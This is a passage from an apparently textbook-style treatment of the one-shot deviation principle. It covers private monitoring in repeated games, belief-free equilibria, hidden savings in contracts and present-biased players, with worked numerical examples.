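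Some restriction of the second kind may be desirable even when the principle doesn't need it. *Perfect Bayesian Equilibrium* (Watson, 2025) gives an example in which a sender chooses how informative a test will be without knowing whether the state is 0 or 1, which are equally likely. A receiver sees the chosen test and its result, then decides whether to act. Acting gives the receiver 1 in state 1 and −2 in state 0. The sender always wants the receiver to act, and would do best with a test that always reports 1 in state 1 and reports 1 half the time in state 0. After a report of 1, state 1 has probability 2/3, which is just enough for the receiver to act. Under the weakest definition of perfect Bayesian equilibrium, however, the receiver may respond to this choice of test by becoming certain that the state is 0, even though the choice can't reveal the state because the sender doesn't know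 it.

Watson's "plain consistency" rules this out by requiring players to update their beliefs about separate matters separately. It is weaker than Kreps and Wilson's condition and avoids constructing a sequence of trembles, which can be laborious in a complicated game.

### Private signals in the repeated prisoner's dilemma

In the running game, suppose each player gets a private signal, c or d, about whether the other cooperated or defected. Each signal is correct with probability 0.9, and the two players' errors are independent. As before, the payoff a player actually receives reveals no more about the other's action than the signal does.

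Every signal is possible after every pair of actions, so Ann never sees anything that Bob's strategy rules out. Bayes' rule therefore determines her belief after every private history, including those in which she has deviated. Her beliefs meet the updating condition, and discounting makes payoffs in the distant future negligible, so the one-shot principle holds.

The check is harder to carry out when signals are private. Under grim trigger, each player cooperates until first receiving a d signal, then defects forever. With perfect monitoring, both players knew whether they were in the cooperative or the defecting state. Now Bob's state depends on signals that Ann doesn't see, so her expected payoff depends on the probability that he is still cooperating.

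| Ann's actions so far | Her signals | Probability that Bob cooperates next period |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperated once | c | 0.90 |
| Cooperated once | d | 0.90 |
| Cooperated twice | c, c | 0.89 |
| Cooperated twice | c, d | 0.45 |
| Cooperated, then defected | c, c | 0.10 |
| Cooperated, then defected | c, d | 0.05 |

Ann's own deviations change her beliefs here, and they should, because if she defects, Bob will probably see a d and start to defect. In the entry example, her move had no effect on Bob.

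The first two rows show that grim trigger fails. Bob always cooperates in the first period, so if Ann sees a d, she knows it is an error. Whichever signal she sees, Bob continues to cooperate with probability 0.9, so she faces the same decision. Yet under grim trigger she must cooperate after c and defect after d. Both actions can be optimal only if she is indifferent between them. With a public signal, she had a reason to defect after d, because Bob had seen the same signal and would defect too.

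For other strategies, the check may not fail so early. Ann has 4ᵗ possible private histories after t periods, since she can take one of two actions and see one of two signals each period. A strategy with two states can generate infinitely many beliefs, each with its own inequality to check.

### Checking a range of beliefs

Christopher Phelan and Andrzej Skrzypacz found a way to recover a finite list of checks when players use automata. So did Michihiro Kandori and Ichiro Obara, who treat a player's problem as a one-person decision problem with a hidden state, namely the state of the other player's automaton. If Ann thinks Bob is in the first of two states with probability b, her gain from a one-shot deviation is

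b × (gain if he is in the first state) + (1 − b) × (gain if he is in the second).

This is a straight line in b, so if the deviation is unprofitable at both ends of a range of beliefs, it is unprofitable everywhere in between. For each state of Ann's own automaton, we therefore need only find a range that contains every belief she could hold there and check the deviation at both ends.

We can apply this to the joint project from the discussion of public signals. Suppose each player now independently misreads the signal with probability 0.01, and neither knows what the other read. Both cooperate in the first period, and after that each follows their own reading of the last signal. If both players follow this plan from the next period onward and δ = 0.9, Ann's continuation payoffs are as follows.

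| | Bob is about to cooperate | Bob is about to defect |
|---|---|---|
| **Ann cooperates today** | 2.479 | 1.894 |
| **Ann defects today** | 2.394 | 1.956 |

Cooperating is better for Ann if she believes Bob will cooperate with a probability of at least about 0.42, and otherwise defecting is better. Whatever the two have done, the chance of a good signal was between 0.2 and 0.9. By Bayes' rule, the probability she assigns to Bob cooperating is therefore at least 0.95 after a good signal and at most 0.09 after a bad one. The plan passes the one-shot deviation check after every private history, although Ann is almost never certain what Bob will do.

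This works because both players read the same underlying signal, so Ann can infer a lot about Bob's reading from her own. When errors are independent, as in the grim trigger example, she may learn nothing about his signal from hers.

### Making beliefs irrelevant

Another approach is to choose strategies for which beliefs don't matter. In a belief-free equilibrium, which Jeffrey Ely, Johannes Hörner and Wojciech Olszewski defined in 2005, each player's continuation strategy is a best reply whatever private history the other player has had.

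Ely and Juuso Välimäki had constructed such equilibria for the prisoner's dilemma in 2002. We can apply their idea to the running game with independent signals that are correct with probability 0.9. Suppose δ = 0.9 and both players start by cooperating. A cooperating player who sees a d switches to defection with probability 0.085. A defecting player who sees a c returns to cooperation with probability 0.171. Otherwise, players repeat their last action.

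With these probabilities, Ann's continuation payoff is 2.875 when Bob is cooperating and 1.25 when he is defecting, whatever she does. There are only two comparisons to make:

- If Bob is cooperating, Ann gains 1 today by defecting, which adds 0.1 to her average. This raises the probability that he switches by 0.8 × 0.085 = 0.068, which costs her 0.9 × 0.068 × 1.625, or about 0.1.
- If Bob is defecting, Ann loses 2 today by cooperating, which takes 0.2 from her average. This raises the probability that he returns to cooperation by 0.8 × 0.171 = 0.137, which is worth 0.9 × 0.137 × 1.625, or about 0.2.

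She is indifferent in both cases, so she doesn't need to know which one she is in. Any strategy is a best reply for her, including the one that makes Bob indifferent. The same construction gives each player 2.875 whenever δ is at least about 0.61, but the switching probabilities have to change with δ. If δ were slightly lower than the players had assumed, Ann would always defect. Blackwell equilibria exclude this kind of dependence on δ.

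In some games, belief-free equilibria can't produce every payoff the folk theorem allows, even when players are patient and signals are nearly exact. Takuo Sugaya proved a much more general folk theorem in 2022. It covers any number of players and almost all private signal structures, provided each player has enough possible signals, and it needs neither direct communication nor a public random device. The payoffs must exceed a minmax level calculated for punishers who don't randomise. His equilibrium divides the game into long blocks. Players don't need to know each other's histories at the start of a block, but their beliefs matter within it. They also use their actions to send messages during the block.

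Vilaça and Rodrigues (2016), in *Accountability in Dynamic Networks*, apply a similar idea to computers that exchange messages over a changing network without knowing how it will change. They require each computer's behaviour to be a best reply after every history and for every network that could arise, instead of giving the computer a belief about the network. Cooperation is then possible only if news of a deviation can always get from the victim to somebody who later interacts with the deviator. Some file-sharing networks don't meet this condition, because users with different interests rarely interact.

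### Learning who deviated on a network

Players who each saw only part of what happened may be able to agree on it if they can talk. *A Folk Theorem for Indefinitely Repeated Network Games* (Benso, 2025) studies players who see only the actions of their neighbours on a fixed network and can send free messages to any group of neighbours in every period.

The folk theorem holds for perfect Bayesian equilibrium if the network is 2-connected, meaning that it stays connected if we remove any one player, under the usual assumption about the dimensions of the payoff set. Jérôme Renault and Tristan Tomala had shown that the theorem fails for some payoffs if the network isn't 2-connected. Marie Laclau had proved the positive result for four players, and Benso extends it to any number.

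One connection is not enough. Suppose Ann, Bob and Carol stand in a line with Bob in the middle. Carol can't see Ann, so she learns about Ann's actions only from Bob. Bob may want to accuse Ann falsely, because the equilibrium rewards players after they have carried out a punishment, and Ann can warn Carol only through Bob.

If Dan joins as a neighbour of both Ann and Carol, the four form a ring. Bob sends his accusation to Ann and Carol together, and Ann knows that it is false. She can tell Dan, who tells Carol, but Carol then needs a way to decide between two conflicting reports. In Benso's protocol, each message carries a random number that serves as a key. Ann passes on the key from Bob's false message, and Carol can compare it with the one she received from him. Dan did not receive Bob's message, so he couldn't have invented the matching number. The keys can be any number between 0 and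 1, so the chance of guessing one is zero. In a real system, where messages have limited length, the chance would be above zero.

After a deviation, players spend a fixed number of periods spreading the news while continuing their current actions. If the longest cycle in the network has n players, this takes n − 3 blocks of 2n − 3 periods each, or 5 periods in total for a ring of four and 27 for a ring of six. The punishment and reward phases follow, as in Fudenberg and Maskin's proof.

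A player who has seen or heard something unexpected must form a belief about its cause. Benso's proof restricts these beliefs in only two ways. If what a player has observed is compatible with nobody having deviated, the player believes that nobody has. If it is compatible with players having deviated only one at a time, the player believes that no two deviated together. Following the strategy is optimal under any beliefs that meet these two conditions. Histories with simultaneous deviations don't affect whether one player gains by deviating alone, so Benso does not specify strategies or beliefs after them.

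## Hidden actions that carry over, and preferences that change

With private signals, Ann's past actions mattered because they affected what Bob was likely to do. A hidden past action can also matter directly, by changing what a player gains from her next choice.

Suppose a worker decides whether to secretly save some of her pay, and later whether to work or shirk. Her employer sees only the results, which depend partly on luck, and pays her less when they are bad. Her total payoffs are as follows.

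| | Works | Shirks |
|---|---|---|
| **Does not save** | 10 | 9 |
| **Saves** | 9.5 | 11 |

Savings would help her get through a pay cut, so they make shirking more attractive. Shirking also makes a pay cut more likely, which makes savings more useful.

The employer wants the employee to work and not to save. She gets 10 if she complies, 9.5 if she only saves, 9 if she only shirks, and 11 if she does both. Someone who checked her choices only where she has not saved would therefore wrongly conclude that she cannot gain by deviating.

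The one-shot deviation principle still holds, because it also requires a check after she has saved. With that check included, she has a profitable one-shot deviation whatever the plan prescribes after saving. If the plan is for her to work at that point, she gains 1.5 by shirking. If the plan is for her to shirk, she gains 1 by saving in the first place, because following the plan afterwards gives her 11.

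Tit-for-tat also passed an incomplete check. But there Bob could see Ann's defection, so a different plan could have him respond to it. The employer can't pay savers differently, because he doesn't know who has saved.

### Contracts that keep track of a deviator's payoff

In the joint project with public signals, one check per public history was enough because Ann's past actions did not affect what she could gain from then on. When workers can save, one check is no longer enough, because two workers with identical records may want to do different things next and the employer can't tell them apart.

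*A Recursive Formulation for Repeated Agency with History Dependence* (Phelan and Fernandes, 1999) develops a method for handling hidden actions that affect later periods. Contract theorists usually describe the rest of a contract by the payoff it promises to an agent who has followed instructions. Phelan and Fernandes add a "threat keeping" constraint, which limits what the same contract gives an agent who has secretly deviated.

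In the example, the promise is 10 and the threat, the most a saver can get, is 11, so the worker would rather save. Suppose the employer changes the later pay so that a saver who shirks gets 9.8, and leaves the other three payoffs as they are. The threat is now 9.8, which is less than the promise, so the contract passes. The employer has to account for both the promise and the threat when designing the later pay, even if nobody ever saves.

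If the worker could have saved one of several amounts, the contract would need a payoff for each. In *Recursive Optimal Mechanisms With History-Dependent, Privately-Observed Shocks*, Phelan also adds state variables to handle persistent private shocks, and points out that the best mechanisms are generally inefficient after the fact. Terms that exist only to deter an earlier deviation can still apply after the opportunity for it has passed.

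If savings can be any amount, the contract must track infinitely many payoffs. Kocherlakota (2004) argued in *Figuring out the Impact of Hidden Savings on Optimal Unemployment Insurance* that the recursive procedures then available were computationally infeasible for this problem.

Checking a given contract is much easier than finding the best one. Once the pay is fixed, the worker faces an ordinary dynamic programming problem in which her savings are part of the state, and we can check single deviations at each level of savings.

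### Why small separate changes can mislead

Economists often simplify the design problem with the first-order approach. They require only that the worker can't gain, to a first approximation, by slightly changing her effort or savings, rather than comparing the recommended behaviour with every alternative.

Suppose cutting effort by x and saving an amount s changes her payoff by

2.5xs − x² − 0.5s².

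If x and s are either 0 or 1, this gives the payoffs in the original table. When both are zero, changing only one of them always lowers her payoff, and both first derivatives are zero, so the first-order conditions hold. But if she changes both by the same small amount z, she gains z². The gain comes entirely from the product xs, which the first-order conditions do not include.

Ábrahám, Koehne and Pavoni (2011), in *On the first-order approach in principal–agent models with hidden borrowing and lending*, give conditions under which the approach is valid in a two-period model. The worker must not become more averse to a given risk as she gets richer, and higher output must be stronger evidence of effort. A third condition, on how effort affects the probability of low output, in effect requires the returns to effort to diminish fast enough. Under these conditions, the worker does not benefit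 from combining less effort with more saving. The proof does not extend easily to more periods, so other researchers have solved longer models with the first-order approach and then checked the resulting contracts numerically.

In Mitchell and Zhang's *Unemployment Insurance with Hidden Savings* (2010), the approach fails. An unemployed person chooses how hard to look for work, and the government can't observe that effort or the person's savings. Somebody who searches less is more likely to stay unemployed, so they save more, and their savings make it easier to search even less. The hardest person to deter is one who has never searched and has been saving all along. Nobody who follows the contract is in that position, yet this person's incentives determine the benefits that everyone gets.

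Mitchell and Zhang avoid the problem of infinitely many payoffs by choosing a special utility function and a cost of effort proportional to effort, which let them guess which incentive constraints matter and then verify the guess. If the government could observe savings, it would keep unemployed people from saving as much as they wanted, so that they would be poorer if they failed to find a job and would search harder. It can't do this when savings are hidden, and consumption has to fall faster during unemployment.

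If a contract lets somebody rest for one period and then search, they can save during the rest in preparation for shirking later. A lottery between searching immediately and never having to search would do better than this contract. If savings were visible, a suitable lottery would only do equally well.

Hidden savings also weaken relationships that no court enforces. Dilmé and Garrett's *Relational Contracts* (2023) studies an employer and a worker who are too impatient to sustain the best constant level of effort. If the worker's savings are hidden, payments and effort eventually decline.

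When several players have hidden states, each must also form beliefs about the others' states. *Dynamic Games With Hidden Actions and Hidden States* (Cole, 1998) gives an algorithm for the sequential equilibria in which a player's private information affects their strategy only through their current hidden state.

### Present bias

In the savings example, the fault was at a history that the check left out. If a player's preferences change over time, the player may want a different plan even when the current one passes the single-period check at every history.

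Present-biased people give extra weight to whatever is happening now. Economists often model this with quasi-hyperbolic discounting, which multiplies all future payoffs by a number β between 0 and 1. In each period, the player's total payoff is

u₀ + β(δu₁ + δ²u₂ + δ³u₃ + …),

where u₀ is the payoff in the current period. If β is 1, this is ordinary discounting. Otherwise, a payoff one period away has weight βδ, but each further period of delay multiplies the weight only by δ.

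Suppose Ann can do a task once, on any day she likes. It costs 1 on the day she does it and returns 1.5 the next day. Let β be 0.5 and δ so close to 1 that we can ignore it. Doing the task today is worth

−1 + 0.5 × 1.5 = −0.25,

so she doesn't do it. From today's point of view, doing it tomorrow is worth

0.5 × (−1 + 1.5) = 0.25,

so she would like to do it then. But tomorrow she will face today's decision again and put it off again.

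The plan "never do the task" passes the one-shot check every day because doing the task immediately always lowers her payoff by 0.25. Yet under today's preferences, she would gain 0.25 if she could commit to doing it tomorrow.

The backward step of the proof fails here. When tomorrow comes, Ann will be better off skipping the task, but evaluated today, skipping it lowers her payoff by 0.25. Ray's consistency assumption rules out this kind of disagreement. The failure does not depend on the distant future, since the change of plan affects only two days.

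### Equilibrium among successive selves

Ann can't choose today what she will do tomorrow, so it may be wrong to count a change in both days' actions as one deviation. In 1956 Robert Strotz argued that a person who can't commit should choose the best plan among those they will actually follow. Later economists, including Robert Pollak, developed this idea by treating the person in each period as a separate player, or "self".

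A Strotz–Pollak equilibrium is a plan from which no self gains by changing its own action, given what the later selves will do. This definition is the one-shot condition. Each self moves only once, so if we treat the selves as different players, a plan that meets the condition is also a subgame-perfect equilibrium among them. The condition does not guarantee that the plan is best for any self.

Selves can sometimes enforce a better plan on each other. Suppose Ann can do the task every day, and δ is 0.9. She resolves to do it daily, but never again after a single lapse. Doing it today is worth −1 + 0.45 × 1.5 = −0.325 by itself, but keeping the resolution is worth 0.5 × 9 × 0.35 = 1.575, so she does the task. Never doing the task is still an equilibrium. The resolution has the same weakness as grim trigger between players who can renegotiate, because after a lapse she would rather forgive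 herself and start again.

Ray describes an example by Bezalel Peleg and Menahem Yaari in which four selves eat a cake in turn. When exactly 3 units remain, the second self is indifferent between eating 1 and eating 3, but the first self is not. With a 12-unit cake, the first self has a best choice only if the second would eat 1 at that point; with a 10-unit cake, only if the second would eat 3. No single tie-breaking rule works for both cakes, so for an equilibrium to exist, the second self's choice must depend on how much the first ate as well as on how much is left.

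*Time Consistent Discounting* (2011) proves that, under its assumptions, a subgame-perfect plan among a person's selves exists even when there are infinitely many selves and chance affects outcomes. It lets the person use a different list of discount weights in every period, so it covers more than present bias.

### Present-biased players in the prisoner's dilemma

Now suppose Ann and Bob are both present-biased and play grim trigger in the running game. A defector gains 1 today and loses 2 in every later period. Defecting is unprofitable if

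1 ≤ 2β(δ + δ² + δ³ + …) = 2βδ/(1 − δ),

which means δ ≥ 1/(1 + 2β). With β = 0.5, the threshold rises from 1/3 to 1/2. The check in the "punish" state passes as before.

Chade, Prokopovych and Smith (2008), in *Repeated games with present-biased preferences*, define an effective discount factor,

βδ/(1 − δ + βδ).

This is the ordinary discount factor that would give the same value to a constant stream of payoffs. At β = δ = 0.5 it is 1/3, the usual threshold for grim trigger.

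The effective factor is less informative about punishments that end. If both players defect for k periods after a defection and then cooperate again, the condition becomes 2β(δ + δ² + … + δᵏ) ≥ 1.

| Periods of punishment | Smallest δ without present bias | Smallest δ with β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.500 | None below 1 |
| 2 | 0.366 | 0.618 |
| 3 | 0.343 | 0.544 |
| 4 | 0.336 | 0.519 |
| Forever | 0.333 | 0.500 |

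With β = 0.5 and δ = 0.9, the effective discount factor is about 0.82. An ordinary player with that discount factor would cooperate under the threat of a one-period punishment, but the present-biased player would not. The bias reduces the weight of the next period most sharply, and a one-period punishment has no later periods to make up for it.

Chade and colleagues prove that, if the players have a public random device, raising β and lowering δ so that the effective factor stays the same never shrinks the set of equilibrium payoffs and may enlarge it. Ordinary players whose discount factor equals the effective factor can therefore reach every equilibrium payoff that present-biased players can.

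### When the selves agree

A player's selves can also conflict in a repeated game, even when the player's strategy passes every one-shot check. Chade and colleagues show this in a prisoner's dilemma where mutual cooperation gives each player 1 and mutual defection gives each 0, while a lone defector gets 2 and a lone cooperator gets −1. They set β = 1/3 and δ = 6/7.

Under their plan, Bob exploits Ann in periods 0 and 1, Ann exploits Bob in period 2, and then both cooperate forever. Any deviation leads to permanent defection, except that if Bob cooperates in period 1, the players skip Ann's turn to exploit him and cooperate from then on.

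Cooperating in period 1 would lower Bob's payoff by 1 immediately and raise it by 2 in the next period. When period 1 comes, the 2 is worth only 2 × 2/7 = 4/7 to him, so he defects as planned. In period 0, however, β applies equally to both later periods, so he compares a loss of 1 with a gain of 2 × 6/7 = 12/7 and wishes he could commit to cooperating. No one-shot deviation from the plan is profitable, but Bob would have a profitable deviation if he could choose his whole future strategy in period 0.

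The conflict arises because a departure lowers the player's payoff now and raises it later, as with the task. Suppose instead that a departure gains g now and lowers the player's later payoffs by a total of L, discounted to the next period using δ. The self who could depart won't do so if g ≤ βδL. An earlier self compares g with δL, which is larger than βδL, so it has even less reason to want the departure.

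A plan has what Chade and colleagues call the punishment property if no departure, at any history, raises the player's continuation payoff from the next period onward. They prove that if such a plan also passes every one-shot check, it is subgame-perfect even when each self can choose all of its player's later actions. Grim trigger has this property, so checking single departures is enough despite present bias.

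In their example, removing the exception is enough. If Bob's cooperation in period 1 also led to permanent defection, he would no longer wish for it in period 0, and the agreed path would stay the same. Chade and colleagues show that a similar change is always possible. If each punishment is replaced with the worst equilibrium for the deviator, as in Abreu's simple profiles, no departure leads to a reward. Every path that passes the one-shot checks under some plan is therefore also the path of an equilibrium in which each player's selves agree.

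This doesn't help Ann with her one-off task, because nobody else can change what follows when she does it. In a repeated game, the other players determine the consequences through their strategies, and they can choose strategies that remove the conflict.

### How severe a punishment can be

With ordinary discounting and a public random device, greater patience never removes an equilibrium payoff. Chade and colleagues found that this can fail under present bias. In one of their games with δ = 0.7, raising β from 11/21 to 12/21 increases a player's lowest equilibrium payoff from 0.100 to about 0.104. The player can always get 0 today and at least 2/11 afterwards, and the higher β gives those later payoffs more weight. The worst punishment the others can threaten from tomorrow onward is unchanged, so some low payoffs are no longer equilibrium payoffs. In games like the prisoner's dilemma, where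 an equilibrium of the stage game gives everybody their minmax payoff, raising β or δ never removes an equilibrium payoff.

Present bias also limits how harsh a punishment can be, because the punished player has to go along with it. As before, let u be the player's payoff in the first period of their own punishment, d the most they could get in that period by departing, and p the discounted average of the whole punishment, judged without β. With ordinary discounting, the player accepts the punishment if p ≥ d. With present bias, the condition becomes

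p ≥ u + (d − u)/β.

In the game with the extra action P, mutual P gives u = −3 and d = −2. The punishment can be as low as −2, the minmax payoff, when β = 1, but no lower than −1 when β = 0.5, however high δ is. This is because a player with β = 0.5 who gives up 1 today needs twice as large a reward later, and that reward makes the punishment milder for the earlier self deciding whether to defect.

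Obara and Park (2017), in *Repeated games with general discounting*, study a much wider class of preferences, including future bias, where a player gives the distant future more relative weight now than they will later. They consider symmetric games in which all players act alike, and define equilibrium by the one-shot condition. The best equilibrium path is constant for every kind of discounting they allow, as it is under ordinary discounting.

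The form of the worst punishment depends on how players discount the future. With future bias or quasi-hyperbolic discounting, a stick-and-carrot path can serve as the worst punishment. With other kinds of present bias, the worst punishment may have to alternate between better and worse periods.

According to Obara and Park's 2015 draft, the worst punishment for a certain class of preferences is milder than the minmax payoff under present bias and harsher than it under future bias, even when players are patient. A punishment below the minmax payoff would be impossible in an ordinary Nash equilibrium. For example, setting β = 2 in the formula above lowers the limit for mutual P to −2.5. Ann could guarantee herself −2 in every period by always defecting, and today she would like to commit to that. But each later self prefers to accept −3 for the sake of the future, so no single deviation is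 profitable.

Obara and Park report that letting several selves agree on a longer finite deviation, instead of letting a player change only one action, makes no difference, provided that every self who takes part has to gain. The last self to deviate would be making a profitable one-shot deviation, which the definition already excludes.

Present bias need not prevent patient players from cooperating. Bernergård's *Folk Theorems for Present-Biased Players* extends Fudenberg and Maskin's folk theorem to players whose discount factor between two successive periods is higher the further away those periods are.

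### Departures that last an instant

In continuous time, the one-shot condition needs a new definition, because changing an action at a single instant has no effect on the total payoff. *Here, there and everywhere* (2026) considers departures that last for a short time ℓ, after which the person returns to the plan. The plan is an equilibrium if any gain per unit of time becomes negligible as the departure gets shorter: for any ε > 0, every sufficiently short departure gains at most εℓ.

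*Variance strikes back* (2025) applies a version of this definition to games with several players whose preferences change over time. Besides present bias, a dislike of variance can cause such changes: an investor may disagree with their later self because today's variance includes risks that will be settled by then. A stronger definition would require that sufficiently short departures bring no gain at all, but some problems of this kind have no equilibrium that meets it.
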